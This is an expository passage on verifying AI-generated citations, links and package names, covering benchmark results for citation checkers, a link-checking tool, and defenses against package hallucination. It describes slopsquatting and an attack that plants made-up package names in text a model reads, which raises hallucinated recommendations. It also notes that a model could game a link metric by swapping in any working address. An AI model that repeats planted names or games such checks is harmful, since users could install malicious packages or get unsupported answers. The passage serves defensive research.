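Checking whether a name exists in a registry is easy, but the registry has to cover everything a model might legitimately name. Python's built-in modules, such as os and json, come with the language and don't appear on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that counting these modules as hallucinations can inflate the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

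Djire and colleagues also check whether a package suits the task. They compare its description with that of a package known to be suitable, and give credit if the recommended package is among the most similar. This measure is rough, since packages with similar descriptions can do different jobs, but it prevents a method from scoring well by recommending irrelevant packages or none at all.

A program can compare a reference's title, authors, year and venue with a database record. Checking whether the source supports a claim is much harder, because a person or a model has to interpret the relevant passage.

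### False alarms in citation checking

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured how well automated checkers detect false references. Their collection contains 2,526 references. Most of the false ones are real references that they altered, for example by swapping the authors or changing a word in the title. The collection tests whether a reference's details are right, but not whether the source supports a claim.

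The table gives results for the 1,119 references in the main set. The detection rate is the share of false references that a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that it flags. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many flags would be right if 2% of references were false:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
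| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |

The DOI lookup checks only whether a reference's DOI works, so it misses false references that have a real DOI or no DOI. The language models judge the whole reference, using memory unless they can search. They catch nearly all the obvious errors, such as a nonexistent venue, but do worst on swapped authors and slightly altered titles.

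Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when false references are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 references were false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag about 18 of them, along with 158 correct references, and an editor would have to check them all. Kim and colleagues recommend using flags only to prompt human review, since each flag effectively accuses an author. The machine learning conference ICLR ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

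Searching databases increased detection but didn't solve the problem of false alarms. Models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers. In a separate set-up, when Sonnet could call a checking program as a tool, its false-alarm rate was about 3.4 times its rate without tools. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts it, and having a person check the other doubtful cases.

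Their program, bibtex-updater, first compares each reference with databases using fixed rules, and a language model then examines only the references the program can't decide. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this caught 99.0% of the false references, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. At that rate, about a third of the flagged references would be false. They developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit on performance.

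Recent papers caused many more false alarms. On a separate set of references to papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of the correct ones. Most models had similar trouble with papers published after their training data ended, presumably because they treated an unfamiliar paper as an invented one. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which have more recent training data, did not get noticeably worse.

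The results also depend on what counts as a false reference, which conferences haven't agreed on. Some of the altered references name a real paper but give the wrong venue or year. If flagging these counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater does better alone than combined with a language model.

### Testing and correcting links

Rao and colleagues did not count a dead link as invented if it had an archived copy, which probably means the page once existed and has since gone offline. Including those links, between 5.4% and 18.5% of the links from their ten systems were dead. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had an archived copy.

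They also collected 168,021 links from three newer models with web search, using expert questions in 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare, where readers may especially need to check the source.

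Their tool, urlhealth, requests each page and reports whether the link works, is dead but has an archived copy, is probably invented, or is unclear. The three models used it to revise their answers to 435 of the questions, which cut their share of dead links to less than 1%. The published figures for GPT-5.1 are low but inconsistent, with 0.6% of its links dead and 1.8% invented.

The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links in the final answers, often because a site blocked automated requests or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of these unclassified links in a real browser, 89% worked or led to a page that existed but blocked access. A system that deleted every unclassified link would remove many links to real pages.

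This experiment measured only whether links worked. A model could improve its score by replacing an invented address with any working one, just as a prefix tree can turn an invented package into an unsuitable real one. Only a comparison of the new pages with the claims would show whether the answers became better supported.

### When anyone can register a name

In a vocabulary like the Human Phenotype Ontology, where curators decide what to add, an identifier's existence is fairly good evidence that it is legitimate. It is much weaker evidence on PyPI or npm, because attackers register package names that models invent (slopsquatting). A prefix tree built from the updated registry will include those names, so PackMonitor would let the model recommend the malicious packages.

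Comparing the package's description with the user's request may not help, because the attacker writes the description. Web addresses have the same weakness, since anyone can register an unused domain and publish a page there.

An attacker might also get a model to repeat a particular name by placing it in text the model reads. Djire and colleagues tested eight small open models with prompts containing made-up package names. The share of nonexistent packages in the answers rose by up to 45 percentage points, and reached 81% to 95% for the programming language Ruby. Giving the models registry information or asking them to review their answers worked better than the decoding changes the researchers tried, though none of these restricted the models to a list of real packages.

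A company could use a list of packages its own staff have approved, which PackMonitor also supports. This gives stronger protection than using the whole registry but takes work to maintain. Freezing the registry list at an earlier date is easier, but it would block every package published after that date, legitimate as well as malicious.
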